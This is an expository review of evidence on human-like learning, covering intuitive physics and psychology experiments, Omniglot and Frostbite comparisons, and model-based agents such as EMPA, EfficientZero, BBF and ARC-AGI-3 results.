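General-purpose models have had mixed results on Omniglot's characters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed several models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test used one drawing of each of Omniglot's 1,623 characters, and GPT-5.2 scored 76%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 77%, and four smaller open models 51% to 57%. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% when the images were photographs of objects such as dogs and guitars.

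Qiu and colleagues report that models did better with familiar scripts than with rare ones, and conclude that the models rely more on familiar content than on geometry. But GPT-5.2 scored 74% on printed English letters, no better than on Omniglot as a whole, so unfamiliarity cannot be the full explanation. The test also differs from one-shot classification because the two matching images were the same drawing at different angles, so the models never had to allow for differences between two people's handwriting.

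Both of those models are now out of date. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) tested newer ones on learning a visual concept, though not a written character, from very few examples. It used generated pictures of animals with unusual combinations of shape, texture and pattern. Each model received one picture that belonged to a new concept and a few that did not, and then had to classify others. Suppose the positive example is a woolly, striped cat, and the negative examples include a woolly dog and a striped bird. If the concept depends on a single attribute, that attribute must be the cat shape.

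Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 90% balanced accuracy, which counts positive and negative cases equally, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reached 89%. The best open model reached 67%, and methods that only measured overall visual similarity reached about 61%. The two leading models were told that the concept depended on exactly one attribute, and that this was a shape, a texture or a pattern, but they did substantially worse without this information. They could rule out hypotheses once they knew which ones to consider, but were worse at working out what kind of difference was likely to matter. BPL got the equivalent information about characters from its designers and its background alphabets.

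A late-2026 multimodal model can be prompted to attempt any of the five Omniglot tasks, but no one appears to have published results for such a model on all five. BPL therefore remains the only system with reported results on the full set, followed by the neuro-symbolic model with four. Omniglot has been public since 2015 and its alphabets are on the web, so a current model may have been trained on the supposedly new characters. A fair test of such a model would need newly invented characters, each drawn by several people.

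## Do people reason about objects and agents by simulation?

BPL can do much of what people do with a new character, but its success does not show that people think in strokes. Lake and colleagues based their claim about human minds mostly on psychological experiments, many of them about the two kinds of start-up software, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Their boldest hypothesis, the intuitive physics engine, is that people predict physical events by running rough simulations in the mind.

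### What infants expect of objects

Infants cannot describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at events. An infant typically watches one event several times until it loses interest. The experimenters then show it two new events, one ordinary and one that seems physically impossible. If infants on average look longer at the impossible one, the experimenters infer that it violated an expectation.

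Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method with five-month-olds in 1985. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Then the experimenters placed a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it should have touched the box. In the other it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already grown bored with that movement. They apparently expected the hidden box to persist and to block the screen. Baillargeon later found the same effect in infants aged four and a half months, and in some aged three and a half months.

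In 1992 Spelke and colleagues tested whether infants expect objects to move along connected paths without passing through one another. Four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen, which rose to reveal the ball on the floor. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor. The infants looked longer when the ball appeared on the floor under the shelf than when it appeared on the shelf, even though they were used to seeing it on the floor. A version with a rolling ball and a barrier gave a similar result at two and a half months. Infants also have different expectations for solids and liquids by about six months, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*.

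A longer look shows that infants can tell two events apart, but it can have several causes. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing of the drawbridge whether or not a box was in the way, perhaps because there was more movement to watch. Baillargeon's control infants, for whom the box stood outside the screen's path, had not looked longer at the full swing. Older children also fail at tasks that babies seem to understand. Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada found in 2000 that two-year-olds searching for a dropped ball tended to ignore the shelf that must have stopped it. Infants' longer looks may therefore not reflect knowledge that they can yet use to act.

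None of these results requires a simulation. Spelke's four-month-olds gave no sign of expecting a ball to keep falling until something stopped it, though a physics engine would normally include gravity. Persistence and solidity look more like constraints that rule out some outcomes, as in Davis and Marcus's example of the creatures in a steel box. Infants also learn at different ages about similar events that a general physics engine would treat alike. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon found that infants looked longer at four and a half months when a tall object disappeared completely behind a short screen, but not until seven and a half months when it disappeared completely inside a short container.

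Ernő Téglás and colleagues came closer to testing simulation in 2011. They showed 12-month-olds objects of different shapes and colours bouncing around inside a container with holes. They then covered the container, and after a delay one object came out. When three objects are alike and one is different, the different one should leave first about a quarter of the time if the delay is long enough for the objects to mix. After a very short delay, the object nearest a hole is the most likely to leave. The infants looked longer at outcomes the model rated less probable, and the relation was almost linear. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, call this fit "astonishingly precise", but they note that the theory predicts only that looking time should fall as probability rises. The objects in the model also move at random, so the result is much stronger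 evidence that infants weigh possible futures than that they know mechanics.

### The tower experiment

For adults, the central evidence comes from Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They asked people whether towers of ten blocks would fall, and compared the answers with those of a model that works as follows:

1. Shift each block a little at random, because an observer sees its position imprecisely.
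2. Add a small random push, on the scale of a light tap.
3. Run an ordinary physics simulator to work out what gravity, friction and collisions do to the blocks.
4. Repeat this many times with new random shifts and pushes, and average the proportion of blocks that fall.

Suppose ten runs with a ten-block tower end with 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 10 blocks on the ground. Something falls in seven runs, so a simple count would give 70%. The model instead uses the average proportion of fallen blocks, which is 50 out of 100, or 50%. If two towers are equally likely to fall, one that collapses completely therefore counts as more unstable than one that loses only its top block.

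The random shifts explain an illusion in which a delicately balanced tower looks unstable. For a block whose shorter side is 5 cm, the shifts that best fitted people's answers had a standard deviation of 1 cm, or 20% of that side. If the block's centre lies 1 mm inside the edge of its support, the block is balanced, but a random shift moves the centre past the edge 46% of the time. A tower with five such joints would stand in only about 5% of simulation runs (0.54⁵ ≈ 0.05, if the joints are independent). Battaglia and colleagues included a tower that balanced delicately in this way, and people judged it one of the most unstable of all, as the model predicts.

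In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers on a scale from 1 to 7, six times each. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.64 with a simulator that had no random shifts or pushes and so computed what would really happen. People's ratings matched what would really happen 66% of the time, so the noisy model predicted many of their mistakes as well as their successes. These people saw what happened to each tower after rating it, but ten others who got no such feedback gave almost the same ratings, so the first group had evidently not learned the task in the laboratory.

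Battaglia and colleagues then tested the same model on other judgments. Ten people judged which way a tower would fall, and their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. In two further experiments, colour indicated that some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. In the last experiment, ten people imagined someone bumping a table that held red and yellow blocks, and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would end up on the floor. Some tables had raised obstacles at the edges, and in some trials an arrow showed the direction of the bump. The accompanying table compares the full model with versions that each lacked one element.

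| Judgement | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (masses ignored) |
| In which direction, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (masses ignored) |
| Which colour falls off, bump from anywhere? | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles ignored) |
| Which colour falls off, bump from a given side? | 0.86 | 0.64 (obstacles ignored) |

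People might instead rely on visible cues, for instance by judging tall towers to be unstable. Battaglia and colleagues tested combinations of such cues, including the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These predicted people's answers less well than the engine did in every experiment, and in a follow-up in which all the towers had the same height. The cue-based rules also had to be adjusted for each experiment, whereas the engine kept most of its settings. The researchers did increase the imagined push for the table experiment, and they chose for each question how to turn the blocks' final positions into an answer.

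People probably run only a few simulations for each judgement. If the true chance of an outcome is 50%, the share of runs in which it happens has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with 100. A person who relied on many runs would therefore give nearly the same answer each time. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement drew on three to seven runs.

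This is good evidence for one part of the descriptive claim, that people can combine familiar objects, masses and obstacles into new scenes and answer new questions about them. A list of cues does not easily explain this ability. It is less clear that people do this by mentally simulating the blocks' motion step by step, because the experiments recorded only their answers.

### Evidence about the process

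Davis and Marcus point out that a formula and a simulation can give identical predictions. For example, a person could in principle use either one to find the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string. They consider earlier research more informative about how the mind works, because it also measured how long people took and where they looked.

In 1996 Daniel Schwartz and John Black showed people two gears of different sizes, one with a knob and the other with a matching groove, and asked whether the knob and groove would meet when the gears turned. People who imagine the gears turning should take longer when the gears have to turn further, while those who compare the two distances along the rims should take about the same time for any angle. Schwartz and Black found both patterns. Realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the movement, and schematic drawings encouraged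 them to compare distances.

In another experiment, Schwartz described two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, with water at the same height in both, and asked which would have to tilt further before it poured. The narrow one would. If the water is 4 cm below the rim, a glass 4 cm wide pours at about 63 degrees and a glass 8 cm wide at 45. Of 20 people who answered without imagining the glasses, 19 got it wrong, while those who imagined tilting them did much better. Imagining a movement can evidently give people access to knowledge they cannot state.

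Mary Hegarty tracked people's eyes as they worked out how a system of pulleys would move, and found that they followed the chain of causes one connection at a time. This method would not work for a falling tower, because the blocks continually push on each other and a simulator has to move them all at once. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman, one of Lake's three co-authors, reported in 2025 that people seem able to imagine only one object moving at a time. If so, people must simulate a ten-block tower much more crudely than the computer simulator that predicts their answers so well.

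People also reason without simulation when a shortcut is available. Kevin Smith and colleagues asked people which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. A noisy simulation fitted most of the answers, but in some scenes the walls were laid out so that every possible path led to one target before the other. People answered correctly in these scenes much earlier than the simulation predicted.

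Brain recordings offer a more direct test. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) reports recordings from monkeys that moved a paddle to intercept a ball hidden for part of its path. Activity in the monkeys' frontal cortex continued to track the ball while it was hidden. This is what one would expect from a simulation that updates an object's position from moment to moment, though the task involved only one ball. The researchers describe the debate about how much people rely on simulation as unresolved.

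### Systematic errors

A noisy physics engine should make mistakes mostly when small differences in a scene change the outcome. Many human errors don't fit this pattern. For example, people overestimate how much an object's mass affects how fast it falls. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a 2023 review, reports that they do so even with real objects they can handle. Random shifts in position would not produce errors in a consistent direction.

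Robert Siegler showed in 1976 that children's answers to balance-beam problems follow simple rules. The youngest compare only the weights on each side, and somewhat older children consider distance only if the weights are equal. Few teenagers use the correct rule, which multiplies weight by distance. Marcus and Davis argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013) that such failures count against the idea of the mind as a near-optimal reasoner. In a supplement, they applied to balance beams a model that other researchers had used for a closely related task.

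Some errors depend on how people have to respond. When Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after the string is cut, many of the drawings were not even roughly right. People did much better when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* proposes more generally that people have both good and bad intuitions about the same physics, and that the task determines which they use. Under this proposal, the drawings don't count against the engine, but the engine is only one source of people's beliefs about physics.

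*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, 2020), which Davis co-wrote, reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with the theory. People predicting physical events committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two events together as more probable than one of the two. In the main experiment, 60 people watched short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped before any collision. For the same scene, at different times, people estimated the probability that the sphere would end up on the grass, and the probability that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would end up on the grass. The average estimates were 37% for the first and 45% for the second, although the second cannot be more probable than the first.

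Counting simulations cannot produce this result. If the sphere lands on the grass in five runs out of ten, it can land there after a collision in at most five. A person who ran new simulations for each question might sometimes, by chance, judge landing after a collision to be more likely than landing at all, but these errors would average out over many people and scenes.

People may have misunderstood the question, perhaps taking it to mean "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is the grass?", so Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tried three wordings with 180 people, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The gap stayed at about seven percentage points for all three. With 100 people and new scenes, they found gaps of 10 points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 4 for a ball that might bounce off a board into a tube, and 5 for a tower containing a block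 of unknown weight. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some other kinds of scene produced no such error. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), the same group added that people predicting physical events often lose track of which object is which and put the events in the wrong order.

### Partial simulation

One way to save the theory is to change how people turn simulations into probabilities. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020 that people correct for having run only a few simulations by moving their estimates towards 50%. In symbols,

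estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β),

where N is the number of runs, S the number in which the event happened, and β the strength of the correction. With β = 1, an event that happens in two runs out of ten gets an estimate of 3/12, or 25%. If people run fewer simulations for complicated questions, and a conjunction happens in one run out of five, it gets 2/7, or about 29%. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention this proposal, but they doubt that anyone has yet shown it can explain the other errors too.

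Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, offered a different reply. They suggest that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. Someone who has to say whether the sphere will land on the grass may forget to move the cannonball. Let H mean that the cannonball hits the sphere, G that the sphere lands on the grass, and s the probability that a person includes the cannonball. Then

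P(G) = s · [P(H) · P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) · P(G | not H)] + (1 − s) · P(G | not H).

The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so people always include it in their simulation, and the answer is P(H) · P(G | H). Suppose the sphere starts over the hole, a hit is 70% likely, and the sphere reaches the grass 80% of the time after a hit and 5% of the time without one. The probability of both events is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A full simulation gives 57.5% for the grass alone, which is higher, so there is no fallacy. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, their answer for the grass alone drops to about 51%, so the conjunction seems more probable.

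The model also predicts where the fallacy should disappear. If the sphere starts over the grass, it will probably land there anyway, and forgetting the cannonball makes little difference. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes. In the four scenes most like the original ones, people rated the conjunction 9 points higher than the single event. Across all 15, they rated it 6 points lower, as logic requires. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the size and direction of the gap when s was set to its best value, 0.87. People still committed the fallacy in a few scenes where the model predicted little or none.

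This account explains the pattern better than the claim that people do not simulate. But Bass and colleagues took the values of P(H), P(G | H) and P(G | not H) from people's ratings, not from a simulator. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that people leave out the cannonball, but it does not show that they simulate the rest, because a person who estimated the three probabilities with rough rules and sometimes forgot the cannonball would make the same errors.

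Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, accept that people often follow rules when reasoning about balance beams. They argue that people use a simple rule, even a biased one, when the effort it saves outweighs the accuracy it loses. For example, if a rule were right 70% of the time, simulation were right 90% of the time, and a correct answer were worth 10 units of effort, the extra accuracy of simulation would be worth 2 units on average. Simulation would then be worth using only if it took less than 2 units of extra effort.

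These replies make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. The original engine ruled out conjunction fallacies. An engine that can omit objects and be replaced by rules is compatible with most errors, unless researchers specify in advance when this will happen, as Bass and colleagues did for one kind of scene. There is separate evidence that people have some general ability to reason about physical events. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) reports that people who do well on one physical task tend to do well on others, beyond what their spatial skills and working memory would predict. The paper also notes that general rules could explain this as well as simulation could.

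### Inferring goals from actions

For intuitive psychology, the corresponding theory is inverse planning. To work back from actions to a goal, it needs to know how probable each action is for a given goal, and it gets this from the assumption that people tend to act efficiently. A common form of the assumption is

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · C(a, s, g)),

where C is the total cost of reaching goal g from situation s if the next action is a, and β is how reliably the person chooses the cheaper option. The probability of a whole series of actions is the product of these probabilities, which Bayes' rule then turns into a probability for each goal.

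Suppose a walker can reach the bakery in four steps by starting left or six by starting right, and the bank in six by starting left or four by starting right. With β = 1, someone heading for the bakery goes left with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 88%. If the two goals were equally likely at first, one step to the left makes the bakery 88% probable, and a second step that favors it by the same ratio makes it 98% probable. The inference also depends on the surroundings. A walker who goes left around the end of a wall may be heading for a bank behind it, but if the wall has a gap that leads straight to the bank, the same detour makes the bank unlikely.

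Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Tenenbaum tested this theory in 2009. People watched a figure move through simple mazes, some of which had such gaps, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three goals. In all three experiments, the best version of the model correlated above 0.9 with the average ratings. That version allowed the figure to change goals in the first two experiments and to make stops along the way in the third. A much simpler rule that used only the latest movement did almost as well in the first experiment, but worse in the second, where people judged what the figure's goal had been at an earlier moment after seeing what it did later.

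As with the towers, the model matches people's answers, but this doesn't establish that they reach them by the same process. The match does show that people's judgements depend on what would have been efficient, which is hard to explain by movement alone. Ullman (2015), in *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, extended the approach to social goals and argued against a pure "classifier" view, in which people would recognise helping and hindering by their visible features. In a planning model, a helper is an agent whose reward goes up when another agent gets what it wants.

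Infants seem to share the assumption that agents act efficiently. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped, a familiar but now inefficient movement, than if it took the new, direct route. Shari Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds also infer preferences from effort. After a character climbed a higher wall for one target than for another, the infants looked longer if it then chose the one it had climbed less for. These looking-time results have the same uncertainties as the ones about objects, but they test the theory's main assumption quite directly.

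### Helpers and hinderers

Lake and colleagues also cited evidence that infants judge how others behave. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden figure with large eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If the infants had chosen at random, the probability that at least 26 of the 28 would choose the helper would have been less than two in a million.

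Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Damian Scarf and colleagues argued in 2012 that the infants may have liked the way the climber bounced happily at the top after the helper's push, rather than the help itself. To settle the matter, ManyBabies, an international network of laboratories, ran its fourth joint study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, met the criteria for analysis. Of the infants who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49% chose the helper. In a nonsocial control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

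The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist. They used films so that every laboratory would show the same events, whereas Hamlin's infants watched a live puppet show, and this difference may have affected the results. But a preference as strong as the original 26 out of 28 should not disappear so completely on film, so it is no longer safe to cite the hill experiment as evidence that infants evaluate others.

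The new result weakens the descriptive claim only to a limited extent. An infant who prefers helpers must have understood what the climber wanted, so the original result, had it held up, would have been evidence for early intuitive psychology. The new result is not strong evidence against early intuitive psychology, because an infant could understand the climber's goal without preferring either of the other two characters. The experiments on efficiency do not depend on infants preferring helpers.

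### Causes and categories

Lake and colleagues also claim that people's concepts are causal, and the evidence for this comes mainly from adults. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone cannot explain why some things belong together. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, others may conclude that he is drunk. They classify him this way by using what they know about the effects of alcohol to explain what he did, since they are unlikely to have stored "jumps into pools in clothes" as a feature of drunk people.

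Bob Rehder tested this idea in experiments where he controlled what people knew. In one type of study, people learned about an invented category, such as a make of car whose members usually have certain features. Some also learned that one feature causes another, for instance that a certain fuel makes the engine run hot. Everyone then rated how likely various items were to belong to the category.

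A causal model makes a prediction here that counting features does not. Suppose that 75% of the cars use the fuel, that 82% of those have hot engines, and that only 10% of the others do. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Hot engine | Normal engine |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual fuel** | 61.5% | 13.5% |
| **Ordinary fuel** | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A car with the unusual fuel but a normal engine temperature has one typical feature, while a car with ordinary fuel and a normal engine temperature has none. The second car is still more probable under the causal model, because it doesn't break the link between fuel and heat. Rehder found that people who knew about this link gave lower ratings to cars that broke it, while people who had learned only the features did not.

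People do not follow causal models exactly. If a fuel has two separate effects, and someone knows that a car uses the fuel, then observing one effect should not change their estimate of the other. In later experiments by Rehder and others, it often did. People seem to expect the typical features of a category to occur together more than the stated causes justify. Participants had learned the causes from written descriptions a few minutes earlier, so these experiments show how readily people use causal knowledge, but not how much of it their everyday categories contain. The experiments also don't bear on simulation, since a person can know that a fuel heats an engine without being able to imagine how.

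## Learning a new video game in minutes

Unlike Rehder's participants, someone starting a new video game has no written list of causes and has to press buttons to work out what affects what. Lake and colleagues made the Atari game Frostbite their second test case because people pick it up in minutes, while the DQN still played it badly after weeks. They suspected that people learn so fast by building a model of the game. The disagreement is over whether learning this fast requires an explicit model, one that represents the game's objects and rules separately from the decision about what to do.

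### Frostbite and the Deep Q-Network

Frostbite is a 1983 video game in which the player guides a small figure across ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo on the shore. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to reach it before time runs out. Water, snow geese, crabs and polar bears are deadly, and fish are worth extra points. The player has to anticipate where the floes will be for every jump, and finishing a level takes a long series of jumps.

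The DQN trained on 200 million frames of the game, or about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight more times. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues compared it with a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours, and it reached less than 10% of the professional's score. Two improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but the learning curve that Lake and colleagues report for the first shows that it improved slowly.

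| Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | below 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

Random play scores about 1.5%, so after two hours the network had learned almost nothing.

These percentages use a measure called "human starts", in which testers start the network from various positions that a person reached while playing. Otherwise, a network could do well by memorising a long series of moves from the opening screen, because an Atari game runs in much the same way each time. Some networks had learned faster or scored higher on other measures, but Lake and colleagues thought it unclear how well those networks would generalise.

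Two of the four authors also played the game. Ullman scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional had averaged 4,335. Both authors had first watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and they describe the experiment as informal. Tessler and colleagues' newcomers are better evidence of the gap between people and the network. Even without instructions, they averaged nearly a third of the professional's score in five minutes of play, while the improved network needed more than 116 hours to reach that share. Whether it is fair to compare adults with a network that starts from nothing is a separate question.

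### The same game with new goals

Lake and colleagues thought flexibility was as telling as learning speed. They listed other goals a Frostbite player might adopt: get the lowest possible score, die as quickly as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. People can attempt any of these straight away, whereas the DQN would need a great deal of retraining.

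The reason lies in what each learner stores. A planner with a model can calculate the value of an action a in situation s as

value(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + value of the best action in s′],

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow. P is the model of the game, and R is the reward, which expresses the goal. If the goal changes, the planner replaces R, keeps P and calculates again. The DQN stores only the final value, in which the two are mixed.

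Reversing the DQN's preferences would not help it play for the lowest score. Suppose that a jump to the left earns nothing but leads to a floe where the player can collect 100 points, while a jump to the right earns 10 points and ends the game. The stored values are 100 for left and 10 for right, because each is the most the player can earn from that jump onward. A player who picks the lower value goes right and gets 10 points. Going left and not collecting the 100 points would have given zero, but the stored values don't show that option.

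This is a good argument for keeping the model separate from the reward. But the planner would work equally well with a neural network that accurately predicted the next screen, so the argument doesn't support symbols or built-in physics.

### What people bring to a new game

In 2017 Pedro Tsividis, Tenenbaum, Gershman and others studied how people learn Atari games. People play competently within a few minutes or a handful of attempts, according to the summary of the results in a later paper from the same group, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues' *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). People learn even faster if they first read instructions or watch an experienced player.

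In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked which kinds of prior knowledge let people learn a new game so quickly. They built a simple game with ladders, a key, a door and enemies, then made versions that hid different visual cues. In one, plain blocks replaced the recognisable pictures, so a ladder no longer looked climbable. In others, things that worked the same way no longer looked alike, or objects were hard to tell from the background. People finished the original game in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when some of the cues were hidden. The most important knowledge was very general, such as the expectation that visible objects matter and that things which look the same behave the same.

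This finding fits Lake and colleagues' emphasis on an early understanding of objects. It also means that part of the human advantage comes from game designers, who draw keys to look like keys. It does not show how players use what they know, because a network could in principle learn the same expectations by practicing many other games.

### EMPA

Tsividis and colleagues then built a machine that starts with such knowledge. They called it EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. Unlike the DQN, it does not have to learn to see, because its input is a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It works in a cycle:

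1. Model: find the description of the game that best explains what has happened so far.
2. Explore: look for kinds of object that have not yet touched each other, and make it a goal to bring them together.
3. Plan: use the most probable description as a simulator, and search through possible series of actions for one that reaches a goal.
4. Act, observe the result and revise the description.

A description has three parts. The first specifies how each class of object moves, for example whether it stays still, flies in a straight line, wanders at random or chases something. The second specifies what happens when objects of two classes touch, such as "the player picks up the key" or "the player passes through the door if it holds a key". The third specifies when the game is won or lost, for instance when no blue objects remain. With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible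 descriptions.

EMPA scores a description θ with Bayes' rule,

P(θ | states, actions) ∝ P(states | θ, actions) · P(θ),

and treats all descriptions as equally probable at the start. It can learn quickly because different descriptions make very different predictions. If a red block moves one square to the right three times in a row, a description in which it flies to the right predicted this with certainty. A description in which it wanders, with an equal chance of staying put or moving in any of four directions, gave it a probability of (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If these were the only two possibilities, three steps would make the first 99.2% probable. EMPA also assumes that objects of one class all behave alike and that a collision always has the same effect, so it can learn from a single touch that a kind of object is deadly.

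Planning is also hard because many games give no reward until the end. EMPA therefore rewards itself for reaching subgoals, such as getting the key that opens the exit, and for each step that brings it closer to a subgoal.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games, made from 27 basic ones by changing the objects, their behaviour or the conditions for winning. Each game had four to six levels. The 300 human players knew only which keyboard keys they could press. Every object appeared as a block of one colour, and the colours varied from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a door. People still typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. The blocks were still easy to tell apart, though, so the expectations that mattered most in Dubey's study still applied.

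Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, which is about 1,600 times lower. By this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and outscored them on roughly two-thirds. An improved version of the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, while the improved DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

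The comparison with the network does little to explain why EMPA succeeds, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, when the network is still acting at random by design. Tsividis and colleagues say they do not regard the network as a serious rival theory of human learning. Their tests of reduced versions of EMPA are more informative. When they replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed at many games. It still built models in the same way, but a model of the rules is of little use if the player never gets far enough to discover how to win.

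EMPA's largest advantage is that its designers gave it a subset of the language many of the games were written in, so it had to find the right description but didn't have to invent the terms. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match the agent's hypotheses less closely, and that systems with less built-in structure might perform as well. EMPA therefore shows that an explicit theory is enough for learning at human speed in games of this type, but leaves open whether one is necessary.

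### Neural networks with two hours of play

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including those in which rewards are rare. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play, which widened the gap in learning speed between deep networks and people.

Other researchers tried to reduce the amount of play. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a benchmark that allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about an hour and 51 minutes, which is close to the professional's practice time. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% on this benchmark, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human tester's score. So it matched or beat the tester on at least half of the games.

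EfficientZero learns a model of a game without being told that the game contains objects. One part of the network compresses the screen into a set of numbers. Another predicts how each action will change those numbers and what reward will follow, and the system searches through these predicted futures before it acts. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") also exceeded human-level performance on the benchmark as a whole, but without search. Like the DQN, it chooses actions directly from learned values, although its training involves some modelling because it learns to predict its own later internal states.

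These systems show that neural networks can learn Atari games in two hours. Lake and colleagues never said this was impossible, though their comparison could easily give that impression. BBF is also evidence against the stronger view that learning this fast requires planning with an explicit model.

The overall scores don't show how much results vary between games. On Frostbite, EfficientZero scored about 300 points, only about 5% of the way from random play to the professional's score. Both systems also learn each game from scratch, and neither offers an easy way to adopt a new goal. BBF, like the DQN, stores values for one goal. EfficientZero's model is better suited to a new goal, but it learned mainly to predict what matters for the original score and may leave out something another goal depends on.

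### Games that nobody has played before

By 2025 the leading systems were language models, and old games had become a poor test for them. Guides to Frostbite have been on the web for years, so a model that plays it well may have been trained on them. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed testing machines on games whose rules, objects or aims the player does not know at first. Their group includes Tenenbaum, Gershman and François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests of reasoning. They argue that changing a game's layout or colours is not enough, because a system may still be able to use what it already learned about the rules.

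Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one particular environment, Ω₁, from the more abstract knowledge, Ω₂ and above, that makes some environments seem more plausible than others. After observing e, a learner should update its beliefs by

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) · P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) · …

A street map of New York belongs to the first level. Everyday physics belongs to the second because it still applies after a move to another city. In this scheme, people learn quickly because their knowledge at the upper levels already rules out most possible games. Ying and colleagues want tests to measure both a system's final score and how efficiently it builds and revises the lowest level through its own actions.

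ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, is the best-known test of this kind. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and ARC Prize keeps some games secret so that it can test systems on games they cannot have memorised. People can solve every game, though any one person may not solve them all.

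For each completed level, the ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions the system took with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level with no more actions than the human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% at the launch and 7.78% in July.

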